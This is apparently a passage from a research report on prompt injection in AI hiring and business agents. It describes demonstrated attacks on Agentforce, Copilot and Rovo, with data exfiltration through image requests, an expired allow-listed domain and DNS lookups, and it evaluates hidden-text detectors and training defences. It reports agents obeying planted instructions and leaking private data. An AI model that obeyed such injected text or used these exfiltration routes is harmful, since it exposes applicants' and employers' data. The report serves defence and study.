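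Nothing happened until an employee asked the agent to check the new lead, answer the person's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent followed both the list and the employee's request, looked up the email addresses and produced the image. The request for the image then sent the addresses to Noma's server.

The employee's request in the demonstration helped the attack, because it told the agent to answer the lead's questions and the planted text consisted largely of questions. A request for only a summary might not have triggered it. Still, recruiters often have to answer applicants' questions, so an assistant that drafts emails is likely to get similar requests.

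Salesforce's Content Security Policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load images, should have blocked the image. But one domain on the list, which had a Salesforce-like name, had expired. Noma bought it for $5, and the browser still allowed images from it.

Noma is right that the theft required a way around this list, but the expired domain may not have been the only one. The list Noma published also allowed any address under amazonaws.com, where Amazon's customers can host their own files. An attacker might have been able to rent space there and collect the requests without buying a domain.

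Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Martin (2025) reports in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* that Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents on September 8, and that Noma disclosed the flaw publicly on September 25. Salesforce also regained control of the expired domain. The Hacker News gives the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale.

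Both repairs blocked the route by which data left but did not prevent the injection. Willison says vendors have usually fixed such flaws this way. This is sensible because nobody can reliably stop a model from following planted text, but it works only until someone finds another route.

*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, an attack Zenity found in 2026. It used the same web form and got around the list of trusted addresses with domain name system (DNS) lookups. Before a computer can contact a website, it has to find the site's numerical address. If the computer hasn't stored the answer, the query normally ends up at a server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data placed in the name being looked up, even if the computer never requests a page.

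A domain name can have at most 253 characters, so sending out the contact details of 400 applicants would take about a hundred lookups. Zenity took company names and deal sizes, but said it could have used the planted text to request anything the agent's search tool could reach. Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing it on August 18.

### EchoLeak and Rovo

Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs had published in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and documents. An attacker emailed planted text to an employee, and Copilot later put private data into an image address. The request for the image went through a Microsoft domain that the software trusted, and the data left automatically.

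Unlike in ForcedLeak, the attacker needed only an employee's email address, not a form or account. This difference matters to employers because job advertisements often include a recruiter's address.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability that allowed data theft. Zenity could dispute that, since it says its technology chief demonstrated a zero-click attack on the same product in 2024. Both companies sell security products and have an interest in being first.

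PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* (August 5, 2026) describes an attack on Rovo, Atlassian's assistant. A user uploaded a file containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some work tickets. Rovo collected tickets and internal documents, added their contents to a web address on the attacker's site, and opened that address without asking for approval.

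The attack worked even when the employer had turned off web search for the whole organisation. That setting disabled searching, but Rovo could still use the tool for opening search results, which accepted an address that Rovo had composed itself. An administrator could therefore have thought the channel was closed. Blocking the tool alone would not have been enough, because Rovo could also leak data by displaying images.

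Two days later, the security company Varonis published a different attack on Rovo, called RovoBlast. A user had to click the attacker's link, which started a Rovo session with the attacker's instructions already in it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that Rovo listed Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace among the services it could read, along with Atlassian's own products. The attack could therefore have exposed data from those services as well as work tickets.

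Atlassian fixed the link flaw on July 8, 2026, but may not have fixed the file attack. PromptArmor had reported the file attack on May 23 and said Rovo was still vulnerable when it published its findings. The Hacker News (2026) noted on August 8 that neither disclosure established whether the July fix also covered attacks through files. The file attack matters more in hiring because recruiters handle applicants' files all day and can't treat every one as suspicious.

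### Clicks, approvals and zero-click attacks

Security companies call an attack "zero-click" if the victim doesn't have to click anything the attacker supplied. The attack on the McKinsey replica needed no human action. According to Poireault, SalesBleed needed no action from the victim, because the agent's normal work triggered it. ForcedLeak did require an employee to ask about the lead, and the Rovo file attack required a user to upload the document. Such requirements offer little protection in hiring, because recruiters ask about applicants and open their files as part of their job.

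Requiring approval helps only if the approval comes before the data leaves. In the attack on Notion, the software asked the user whether to trust the outside website only after it had saved the edit and the browser had requested the image, so refusing did not stop the leak. The software should also show what it is about to send, since a recruiter can't judge a request from the website's name alone.

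According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the company began requiring a person's confirmation for several more Agentforce actions in August 2025 because of prompt injection. These actions include updating a customer's contact details, opening a support case and adding a comment to one. Confirming comments would help prevent data theft through a shared ticket, but not through an image that loads as soon as the agent's answer appears.

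If the payroll employer required a recruiter to approve every email, the mailer could no longer send candidate data automatically. The recruiter would still have to notice other applicants' details in a draft that might be mostly ordinary text, and with 400 applications to get through, might approve many drafts after only a glance. The assistant could also still send data out through its web requests.

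### Known thefts

There is no confirmed public case of someone stealing candidate data through prompt injection. ForcedLeak, SalesBleed, EchoLeak, and the attacks on Notion, Superhuman and Rovo were all demonstrations by researchers, most of whom work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. The affected vendors' fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real, but not that criminals used them.

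Researchers at Capsule Security carried out the attacks described in OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry therefore isn't evidence of a criminal theft, although it reports that the flaws in Copilot Studio and Agentforce were "exploited in practice" and caused direct harm.

Companies also suffer data theft by other means. Salesforce's 2025 advisories mention a security incident involving Drift, an outside app connected to its software, and later extortion attempts against its customers, but don't link either to prompt injection. A criminal who can get in through a connected app or a deceived employee may have little need to try it.

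A successful injection could also be hard to find afterwards. When PromptArmor's test user reopened the conversation with Rovo, the conversation showed the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the request that had sent the data out. An employer would have to look for such a request in its network or tool logs, if it kept them.

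## Can injected text be caught before the model reads it?

An employer can often catch hidden text in a resume before a model scores it, because software can check whether a person could see the text. If an applicant puts the message in visible text, the software has to judge it mostly by its wording, which works much less well.

Both of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues built for their hireEZ study look for text that a person couldn't see.

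### Measuring what a person could see

The Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD) first takes four measurements that don't need a language model. It marks a piece of text as suspicious if any of them falls below a threshold.

| Check | What HCD measures | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Font size | Size of the letters | Below about 4 points |
| Colour distance | Difference between the text's colour and the background's | Below 15 |
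| Pixel variance | How much the brightness varies where the text should appear | Standard deviation below 3 |
| Ink density | Share of that area that differs from the background | Below 1.5% |

Software describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. The distance between two colours is the square root of the sum of the three squared differences. Black is about 442 from white, while a grey with all three amounts at 247 is about 14 from white, so text in that grey on a white page fails the check. Pixel variance and ink density are measured on the rendered page, so they can reveal text that has a normal size and colour in the file but is transparent or never drawn.

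About 98% of resumes contain nothing suspicious and pass. For the rest, HCD sends only the suspicious excerpts to a language model (GPT-5 in the study). The model classifies each excerpt as an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident, and HCD flags the resume if it finds at least one attempt.

In this second step, the model reads text that an applicant may have hidden, and that text could include an instruction to treat it as accidental. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this risk. The payroll employer could avoid it by having a person check the excerpts, since only about eight of its 400 resumes would have any.

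The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA) turns each page into an image and separately extracts the text from the file. It gives both to a model that can process images, which lists any extracted text it doesn't find in the image and judges whether someone hid it on purpose. VDA could catch tricks that HCD's rules don't cover, such as a letter table that makes the extracted words differ from the visible ones. But the model can overlook details in a long resume or report plainly visible text as hidden.

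### How often the detectors are right

Both detectors finished on 62,029 of the 83,277 resumes from hireEZ's matching product. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to VDA timing out on unusually long resumes, such as those of more than 20 pages. A quarter of applicants are unlikely to have sent resumes that long, so VDA may also have failed on some of ordinary length. If a detector times out, the employer should have a person check the resume. Otherwise, an applicant could avoid detection by making the file slow to process.

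The researchers then checked samples by hand. They counted a case as real if the text was where the detector reported it, was barely visible to a person, and looked like an attempt to manipulate screening.

| Flagged by | Resumes | Checked by hand | Real cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| HCD only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| VDA only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

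A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. HCD flagged 517 + 276 = 793 resumes. If the samples are representative, all of the 517 flags and 60% of the 276 were correct, for a total of 682.6. Dividing that by 793 gives a precision of 86.1%. For VDA, the same method gives (517 + 41) ÷ 602, or 92.7%.

An employer that runs both detectors can choose to act when either one flags a resume or only when both do. The same samples give an estimate for each choice.

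| Act on a resume if | Resumes flagged | Estimated real cases | Precision | Wrong flags per 400 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCD flags it | 793 | 683 | 86% | 0.7 |
| VDA flags it | 602 | 558 | 93% | 0.3 |
| Either flags it | 878 | 724 | 82% | 1.0 |
| Both flag it | 517 | 517 | 100% | Near 0 |

Waiting for both to agree nearly eliminates wrong flags, but it misses about 29% of the real cases that at least one detector found.

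The hand check of unflagged resumes was too small to show how many cases both detectors missed. If 1% of the 61,151 had hidden text, the detectors would have missed about 600 cases, nearly as many as they found, but a sample of 100 would have more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them.

HCD takes 1.35 seconds and costs about $0.0001 per resume, while VDA takes about 25 seconds and costs $0.0134. Checking 200,000 resumes would cost hireEZ about $20 with HCD and $2,680 with VDA. The payroll employer could easily afford both, since even VDA would cost about $5 per vacancy.

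### Detectors that read only the words

Most available detectors are designed for prompt injection in general and examine only the extracted text. Zhang and colleagues tried three of them on resumes.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model to check a text for injections and remove any it finds. The method shares its name with the security company that demonstrated the Notion attack. PromptGuard is a small classifier that Meta trained on a large collection of attacks.

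In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) detect injected instructions by using a model's vulnerability to them. The model has to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection, and the software flags the text if the model fails. They trained the model by alternately improving the attacks and the detector.

The test used 10,000 resumes, of which 100 had hidden text.

| Detector | Injected resumes found, of 100 | Clean resumes flagged, of 9,900 | Precision |
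|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | 87 | About 9,600 | 0.9% |

DataSentinel found the most cases only because it flagged almost everything. With a precision of 0.9%, it flagged roughly 9,700 resumes to catch 87 cases. Picking 9,700 resumes at random would have caught about 97.

PromptArmor and PromptGuard may be better than their results suggest. Both look for orders, which only about one in ten of the injected resumes in this collection contained. PromptArmor's seven detections out of 100 could therefore be most of the orders, and PromptGuard's five could be half, though Zhang and colleagues don't report results for orders separately. The test also can't show how much better HCD and VDA are, because both had already flagged the 100 injected resumes it used.

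No text-only detector could do well on the other 90%. If an applicant hides the name of an accounting program in white type, the extracted text is the same as if the applicant had listed it openly. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) similarly argues that a text-only detector can't distinguish a hidden instruction from one quoted openly in a document about prompt injection.

Text-only detectors can also miss many hidden instructions. Thienpreecha and Subramanian gave PromptGuard the text of PDFs with hidden instructions, and it detected only 25%. Their own detector, which also used the PDF's structure, detected 971 of 973. But they trained it on files from the same generator as the test files, and it did badly on some hiding methods they had left out of training.

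An employer can't rely on a detector's published scores either. On AgentDojo, PromptArmor was run with three OpenAI models, and with each one it missed fewer than 1% of injections and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean texts. In the same test, DataSentinel missed 49% of injections and flagged only 0.1% of clean texts, the opposite of its behaviour on resumes.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 detectors and found that a high rank on one test hardly predicted the rank on another. One detector, PIGuard, found 95% of the injections in one collection and 2% in another when set to wrongly flag 1% of the clean texts in each. PIGuard's developers had trained it on complete examples from the collection where it did well. Liu recommends testing detectors on the text they will process, which for an employer means the job applications it receives.

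### Rare attacks and false alarms

When few resumes contain hidden text, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Suppose four of the payroll employer's 400 resumes have hidden text. A detector that flags all four and 5% of the clean resumes would be right four times and wrong about 20 times, a precision of 17%.

Suppose a share *p* of resumes contain hidden text, and a detector flags a share *t* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is then *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If one resume in a hundred has hidden text, *f* must be about 1% or less for at least half the flags to be correct. Instructions to the model appear in only about one resume in 1,400, so a detector for those would need *f* below about 0.07%.

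*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) shows that a detector with a high test score can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. One of their detectors scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are attacks) with the share of attacks found. Its precision would be 89% if one text in ten were an attack, but only 7% if one in a thousand were.

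The newest general-purpose models also raise many false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested models on web pages containing injections and on a clean copy of each page. GPT-6 Astra scored best overall among models not trained for the task, but it flagged 14–15% of the clean pages. The next table applies several detectors' error rates to the payroll employer's 396 clean resumes. Web pages and generated PDFs differ from real resumes, so only the rows based on resumes are direct evidence.

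| Detector and material | Clean documents flagged | Wrong flags among 396 resumes |
|---|---|---|
| HCD, resumes | 0.2% | About 1 |
| Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector, generated PDFs | 4% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, web pages | 4–5% | 15–19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, web pages | 14–15% | 55–60 |
| DataSentinel, resumes | 97% | About 380 |

The number of false alarms also depends on what the clean documents contain. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. When the clean cases were ordinary, 12% of its alerts were correct, compared with 4% when they all resembled attacks. Shire and Kim's best detector flagged about a third of harmless texts on security topics. An employer hiring security engineers could therefore expect more false alarms than one hiring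 payroll analysts.

The employer should run the detector as a separate step, even if the scoring model can recognise injections. Chen and colleagues looked at cases where a model obeyed an injection during a task. In 74% of them, the same model had flagged the injection when asked only to look for one.

### Messages with nothing hidden

Comparing the page with the extracted text doesn't help detect injections in chat messages, plain emails or interview transcripts, because all of the applicant's words are visible. Only the wording can reveal an injection there, and an attacker can easily change it.

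Barach's detector caught all 64 test documents that used concealment, whatever the wording, but only four of the eight with openly visible injections. The four it missed used phrases that Barach had written to avoid the filter. The documents were synthetic and included no PDFs, so the perfect result for concealment may not hold for real resumes.

Barach argues that applicants must choose between hiding the injected text, which makes it detectable, and leaving it visible, which risks embarrassment if a recruiter reads it. Applicants don't face this choice when a chatbot answers before anyone reads the message, and the argument hardly applies to an email as polite as the one that got the open-source hiring agent to reveal a job offer.

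A chat also gives a detector many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of messages and an honest applicant sends 20, the chance of at least one wrong flag is about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. Ending the conversation after a single flag would cut off many honest applicants.

Some newer detectors keep false alarms low enough for this use. Liu found that the two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a successor to the classifier in the hireEZ test, wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of the clean text that agents' tools returned. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the detectors caught 58–79% of the injections in tool output, but only 10–32% in a collection of emails, tables and code. Such a detector would stop some crude attacks on a chatbot but would probably miss others.

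### Giving the model only the visible page

An employer could also skip detection and give the model only what appears on the page. Software would turn the resume into images, then use optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the pictured letters into text. This would remove most hidden text without anyone having to decide whether the applicant meant to cheat. Barach recommends extracting only the visible text for correctness as well as security.

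OCR makes mistakes, however. Murray's detector, which uses OCR to check suspicious passages against the visible page, wrongly flagged three of 3,257 academic papers. Non-English letters caused two of the errors, and a deliberately tiny font caused the third. An OCR mistake could misspell an applicant's name or omit a qualification, and these errors suggest that this would happen more often to applicants whose names or former employers contain non-English letters.

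OCR can also read text that a person cannot see. Murray's software could read text one shade away from white on a white page, so Murray blurred low-contrast areas before running OCR. Without a similar step, some of the hidden text would still reach an employer's model.

A model that accepts images could read the page directly, but it might report things that aren't there. About half of the cases that only VDA flagged were false positives, often because the model labeled visible text as hidden. A scorer that made the same mistake could overlook a real qualification. Injections can also be harder to detect in images than in text. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score fell from 0.78 on its best text format to 0.38 on screenshots.

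Every later stage would have to use the cleaned text. If the recruiter's assistant opened the original PDF to answer a question, the hidden text would reach a model. Neither OCR nor image reading would remove a false claim or an instruction that the applicant wrote in visible text.

### Attackers who know the detector

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including several detectors. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that revising failed injections made them far more successful against agents.

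Ordinary applicants rarely get enough feedback to do this, but an outsider who applies repeatedly might, especially if the employer uses a detector that anyone can download and test. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which include nearly all the hidden text found in resumes so far. A detector therefore does more to keep hiring fair than to stop someone determined to steal data from the database.

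### Applicants flagged by mistake

If 14% of HCD's 2,030 flags in the full hireEZ collection were errors, about 280 resumes would be wrongly flagged. Many of the applicants probably just used a template with decorative lettering in the background colour or an unusual header. They would have no reason to suspect a problem, because they couldn't see the text that caused it.

Such mistakes are unlikely to affect all applicants equally. Barach points out that unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates an applicant has access to. Barach's detector also looks for invisible characters, including one that is a normal part of Persian spelling. An applicant who included a Persian name or job title in its original spelling could trigger the detector without trying to deceive anyone.

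Barach recommends sending flagged resumes to a person, with the evidence, instead of rejecting them automatically. HCD makes the review quick because it reports the exact text and its location. The notice to the recruiter should call the finding hidden text, not fraud, since a template or recruitment agency may have added it.

The employer can meanwhile score the resume without the hidden text. If HCD was wrong, the applicant usually loses nothing, because a recruiter couldn't have read that text. Removing text that VDA flagged is riskier, since VDA sometimes flags visible text as hidden, and the employer could delete a real qualification. If the reviewer still suspects manipulation, the employer can show the applicant the excerpt and ask for an explanation before deciding.

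## Can the model be made to ignore instructions in a document?

An employer can make a model much less likely to obey an instruction in a resume, but can't guarantee that it never will. The employer can change the prompt, which costs almost nothing, or use a model whose developer trained it to resist injections. Both methods mainly target instructions, so they offer less protection against invented skills, which applicants hide far more often than instructions.

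### Markers, warnings and repetition

Prompt-level defences change the text around the resume. Developers can use delimiters, such as a pair of tags, to mark where the applicant's text begins and ends, and add a warning telling the model to treat the marked text only as evidence. Some also repeat the task after the resume, so that the last request in the prompt comes from the employer.

An applicant who guesses the closing tag can type it into the resume and make the text after it look like the employer's. The software should strip copies of the tags from resumes or generate a random tag for each call.

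Akdemir and Levy measured how much such changes helped in tests at Indeed. They tested 12 prompt layouts, each with and without an output field where the model had to report whether the resume contained an injection, for a total of 24 prompts. Every row of the table except the last shows a layout that puts the resume in a tool message. Each figure is the share of 50 runs (ten attack texts on five models) in which the attack worked.

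| Prompt | Ordinary output | With the extra field |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54% | 34% |
| Tags around the resume | 48% | 30% |
| Tags and a warning about tool messages | 40% | 24% |
| Tags and a warning about tool messages and tagged text | 30% | 14% |
| Tags and a warning that this applicant is attempting manipulation | 22% | 12% |
| The same warning directly before and after the resume | 12% | 12% |
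| The same, with the resume in a user message | 4% | 4% |

Tags alone stopped only three of the 27 attacks that worked with no defence and ordinary output. The warnings helped much more, especially when they were blunt and close to the resume. With the best layout, only the chief executive story and the shutdown threat still worked, and only on gpt-4.1-nano. The worst rate, 54%, occurred with two prompts that had no warning.

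The audit *Can AI Judge You?* found a far larger benefit from separating the resume from the employer's rules. An employer therefore can't assume a layout that worked in one study will work as well with its own model.

Indeed's most effective warning accuses every applicant of manipulation, even honest ones. Akdemir and Levy were surprised to find almost no downside, except that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. But they mostly measured how often the model found no evidence for a requirement, and left the effect on overall label quality to future work. An employer should check that honest applicants get the same scores with and without the warning.

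Akdemir and Levy also wrote their ten attack texts in advance and didn't revise them to beat each warning. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including prompt-level methods, training methods and detectors, and their adaptive attacks got past most of them.

### Training a model to tell task from document

StruQ, short for "structured queries", puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the prompt, divided by special tokens. The software removes any of these tokens that appear in the data. Developers then train the model on examples where the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it. An example for hiring might combine a request to list an applicant's skills with a resume that also asks for a poem. The target answer would list only the skills.

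According to *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), StruQ and related methods train a model to maximise the probability of the right answer to the real task when the prompt contains an injection. If *x* is that prompt and *y* is that answer, training minimises −log *p*(*y* | *x*).

SecAlign adds to each training example a wrong answer that obeys the injection. For an input *x* with good answer *g* and bad answer *b*, training increases log *p*(*g* | *x*) − log *p*(*b* | *x*) relative to the same difference in the original model. This directly penalises obeying the injection, whereas StruQ only rewards the right answer. Meta SecAlign applies the same preference training to openly available Llama models.

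Other training teaches the model to rank instructions by source, which OpenAI researchers called an "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. The training examples contain conflicting requests from different roles, and the target answer follows the higher-ranking one. If the conflicting request comes from a document, the target is the answer the model would have given without that request. In a hiring pipeline, the developer's standing instructions would outrank the recruiter's request, and a resume would have no authority.

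An employer that rents a model can't retrain it this way, but it can put the resume in the message role that the developer trained the model to distrust. In Indeed's tests, this alone didn't help. With no warning and ordinary output, attacks worked in 54% of runs with the resume in a tool message, 52% in a user message and 50% in the system message, where they should have been most dangerous. Those models date from 2025, but Edelman and colleagues' experiments with role labels suggest that newer ones still don't rely on the label alone.

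StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign also train on handwritten or template-based injections. Automated attack generators still achieve high success rates against models trained this way, according to He and colleagues.

### What protection costs honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tested a prompt rule and a training method on the LinkedIn profiles from their benchmark. The rule was a single sentence instructing the model to reject anyone trying to cheat the system, so the model penalizes the applicant for an attack instead of ignoring it. Akdemir and Levy prefer to make the attack fail, partly because a tool the job seeker used may have inserted it without permission.

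The training method is called FIDS (Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation). Mu and colleagues took 10,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations with AI, and inserted an unrelated instruction from another example at a random point between sentences. For example, they added a request to list smartphone features to a question about aircraft parts. The training then made the model more likely to identify the stray request and alert the user in its answer.

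The inserted requests were harmless, so the model had to learn to recognise text that didn't belong rather than text that sounded malicious. None of the examples needed to be resumes. But in the aircraft example, the model ended by asking the user for clarification and never answered the original question. A scorer that did this would leave the recruiter without a score.

The next table gives results for one small model, apparently Qwen3 8B. The first five rows show how often attacks raised a rating. The last row shows how many unaltered profiles the model rated as at least a potential match.

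| | No defence | Prompt rule | FIDS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Invented job | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| False notices about the job | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |
| Average of the four attacks | 42.2% | 32.1% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Unaltered profiles accepted | 46.2% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 26.8% |

The prompt rule cut the average attack success rate by 10.1 percentage points but raised the share of profiles wrongly rejected by 12.5 points. FIDS cut the attack success rate by 15.4 points and raised wrongful rejections by 10.4. Using both cut the attack success rate by 26.3 points and raised wrongful rejections by 19.4. Those increases are shares of all profiles, so they understate the effect on people the model would otherwise have accepted. With both defences, it rejected about 42% of them.

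At the same rates, the payroll employer's scorer would accept about 107 of 400 applicants instead of 185, a drop of 78, to resist hidden text in four or five resumes. Some of the 78 may have been poor matches, since Gemini accepted far fewer people than Qwen even with no defence. Still, a defence against cheating shouldn't change the rating of someone who didn't cheat. The drop also casts doubt on the defence's gains against attacks, because a model that is stricter with everyone will raise fewer ratings under attack even if it recognises no more injections.

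Across the benchmark's 12 settings, the prompt rule lowered the average success rate by as little as 4 points, for the small DeepSeek model, and as much as 63 points, for GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning. With GPT-5, it cut the success rate of orders from 83% to 8%, but an invented job still worked 86% of the time.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

Developers often generate training attacks automatically. One model writes injections, another tries to do its task while processing them, and every injection that works becomes a training example. In November 2026, He and colleagues found that a generator that produces more successful injections can lead to a weaker defence.

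Researchers ran two published injection generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 simulated tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and yielded 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

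Each copy then faced three unfamiliar attacks on 40 other tasks. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the counts are small. The main result is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) adds that simple attacks had already broken all 40 tasks on the unprotected model, so the rates describe tasks already known to be vulnerable. The experiment also compares two trained models with each other, so it doesn't show that training made either one worse than no training.

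The explanation from He and colleagues is plausible, however. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse it. Both generators had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of these variations may learn to resist little more than that one trick.

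PIPETTE, their alternative, uses a language model to describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, and builds a dictionary of recurring strategies from those descriptions. A new injection gets an extra reward of *S*(1 − *E*), where *S* is 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and *E* measures, from 0 to 1, how fully the known strategies explain it. A reworded copy therefore gets almost no extra reward. After training on these more varied attacks, the models followed ready-made injections less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their text around 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

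Training can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B finished 40% of them before training on the older generators' attacks, but only 15–16% after learning to copy recorded answers and 26–30% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B, however, finished slightly more tasks after training with PIPETTE than before.

An employer comparing products should therefore ask how many different kinds of attack each vendor trained its model to resist, not just how many attacks. For hiring, the training should include false notices about the job and polite requests for confidential text, which don't resemble an order to ignore instructions.

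### Leading models in late 2026

The best models resist injection far better than those of a year earlier, at least in their developers' tests. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the testing report released with the model in July 2026, that resistance to prompt injection had improved more than any other aspect of agent safety it tested. An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, so the table includes only results reported with that number.

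| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 2.0% |

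The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from the technology news site VentureBeat, and the rest from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The tests differ in difficulty, so only results from the same test are comparable. Results also depend on the setting. The attack that often succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment.

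The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true success rate could be as high as about 2%. The result also applies to the model running inside Anthropic's own software, where other safeguards can make a large difference. VentureBeat reports that safeguards cut the per-attempt success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. An employer that builds its own pipeline around a model may not get the same protection.

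An instruction hidden in a resume is an indirect injection, while one the user types is a direct injection. OpenAI reports a robustness score for each type, where higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives GPT-6 Sol's October 2026 scores as 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection. If the scores count single attempts, indirect injections succeed about 290 times as often as direct ones.

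Independent results are less reassuring. The security company Gray Swan ran a contest with the British and American government AI security institutes in which people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. They succeeded against every model, but that shows only that no model was immune, since even a very low success rate would produce some hijackings in that many attempts. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around office work by PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, reports successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

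The results differ most for Opus 5. Edelman and colleagues got it to carry out nearly 30% of the malicious tasks they planted, though much of the gap may be because their attacker could insert any characters. A low success rate for one set of attacks therefore doesn't predict the rate for another. NIST, the US standards agency, concluded from its own experiments that tests have to adapt as models learn to resist known attacks. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) also presents an adaptive method, based on an October 2026 study of 14 models.

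### One per cent, 400 times

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An outsider who sends 400 applications, each with a 1% chance of success, would then have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^400) of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not fully independent, so the formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed. At 4.7% per attempt, it predicts that 38% of attackers would succeed against Opus 4.5 within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 34% and 63%. The gap arises because the 4.7% average can combine situations that are easy to attack with others where almost every attempt fails. In the extreme case, if one pipeline in a hundred always followed injected instructions and the rest never did, a hundred attempts on the same pipeline would work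 no better than one.

An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because the probability of success rises as the text improves. An outsider can also send applications to many employers and needs only one of them to have a weak system. The success rate for a single attempt is usually the relevant figure for an ordinary applicant who wants one particular job, but it greatly understates the risk from someone trying to steal data.

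### When the hidden text contains no order

A model that ignores every hidden instruction in a resume can still be misled by false claims hidden there. The defences in this section separate the employer's instructions from the applicant's data, and an invented skill is data. If hidden text lists an accounting program the applicant has never used, it contains no instruction that conflicts with the employer's, so ranking instructions by priority does not help.

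FIDS therefore helped least against keywords, reducing their success rate only from 16.3% to 12.3%. The reduction might be even smaller on real resumes, because the benchmark's planted text contained clues that a real resume may lack. FIDS worked better against an invented job, but it also caused some honest applicants to be rejected, which suggests that part of the improvement came from the model being stricter with everyone.

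A planted request that fits the task causes a similar problem. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asking for complete worked answers. One version of the file contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. Solving it didn't contradict the user's request, because it looked like part of the quiz.

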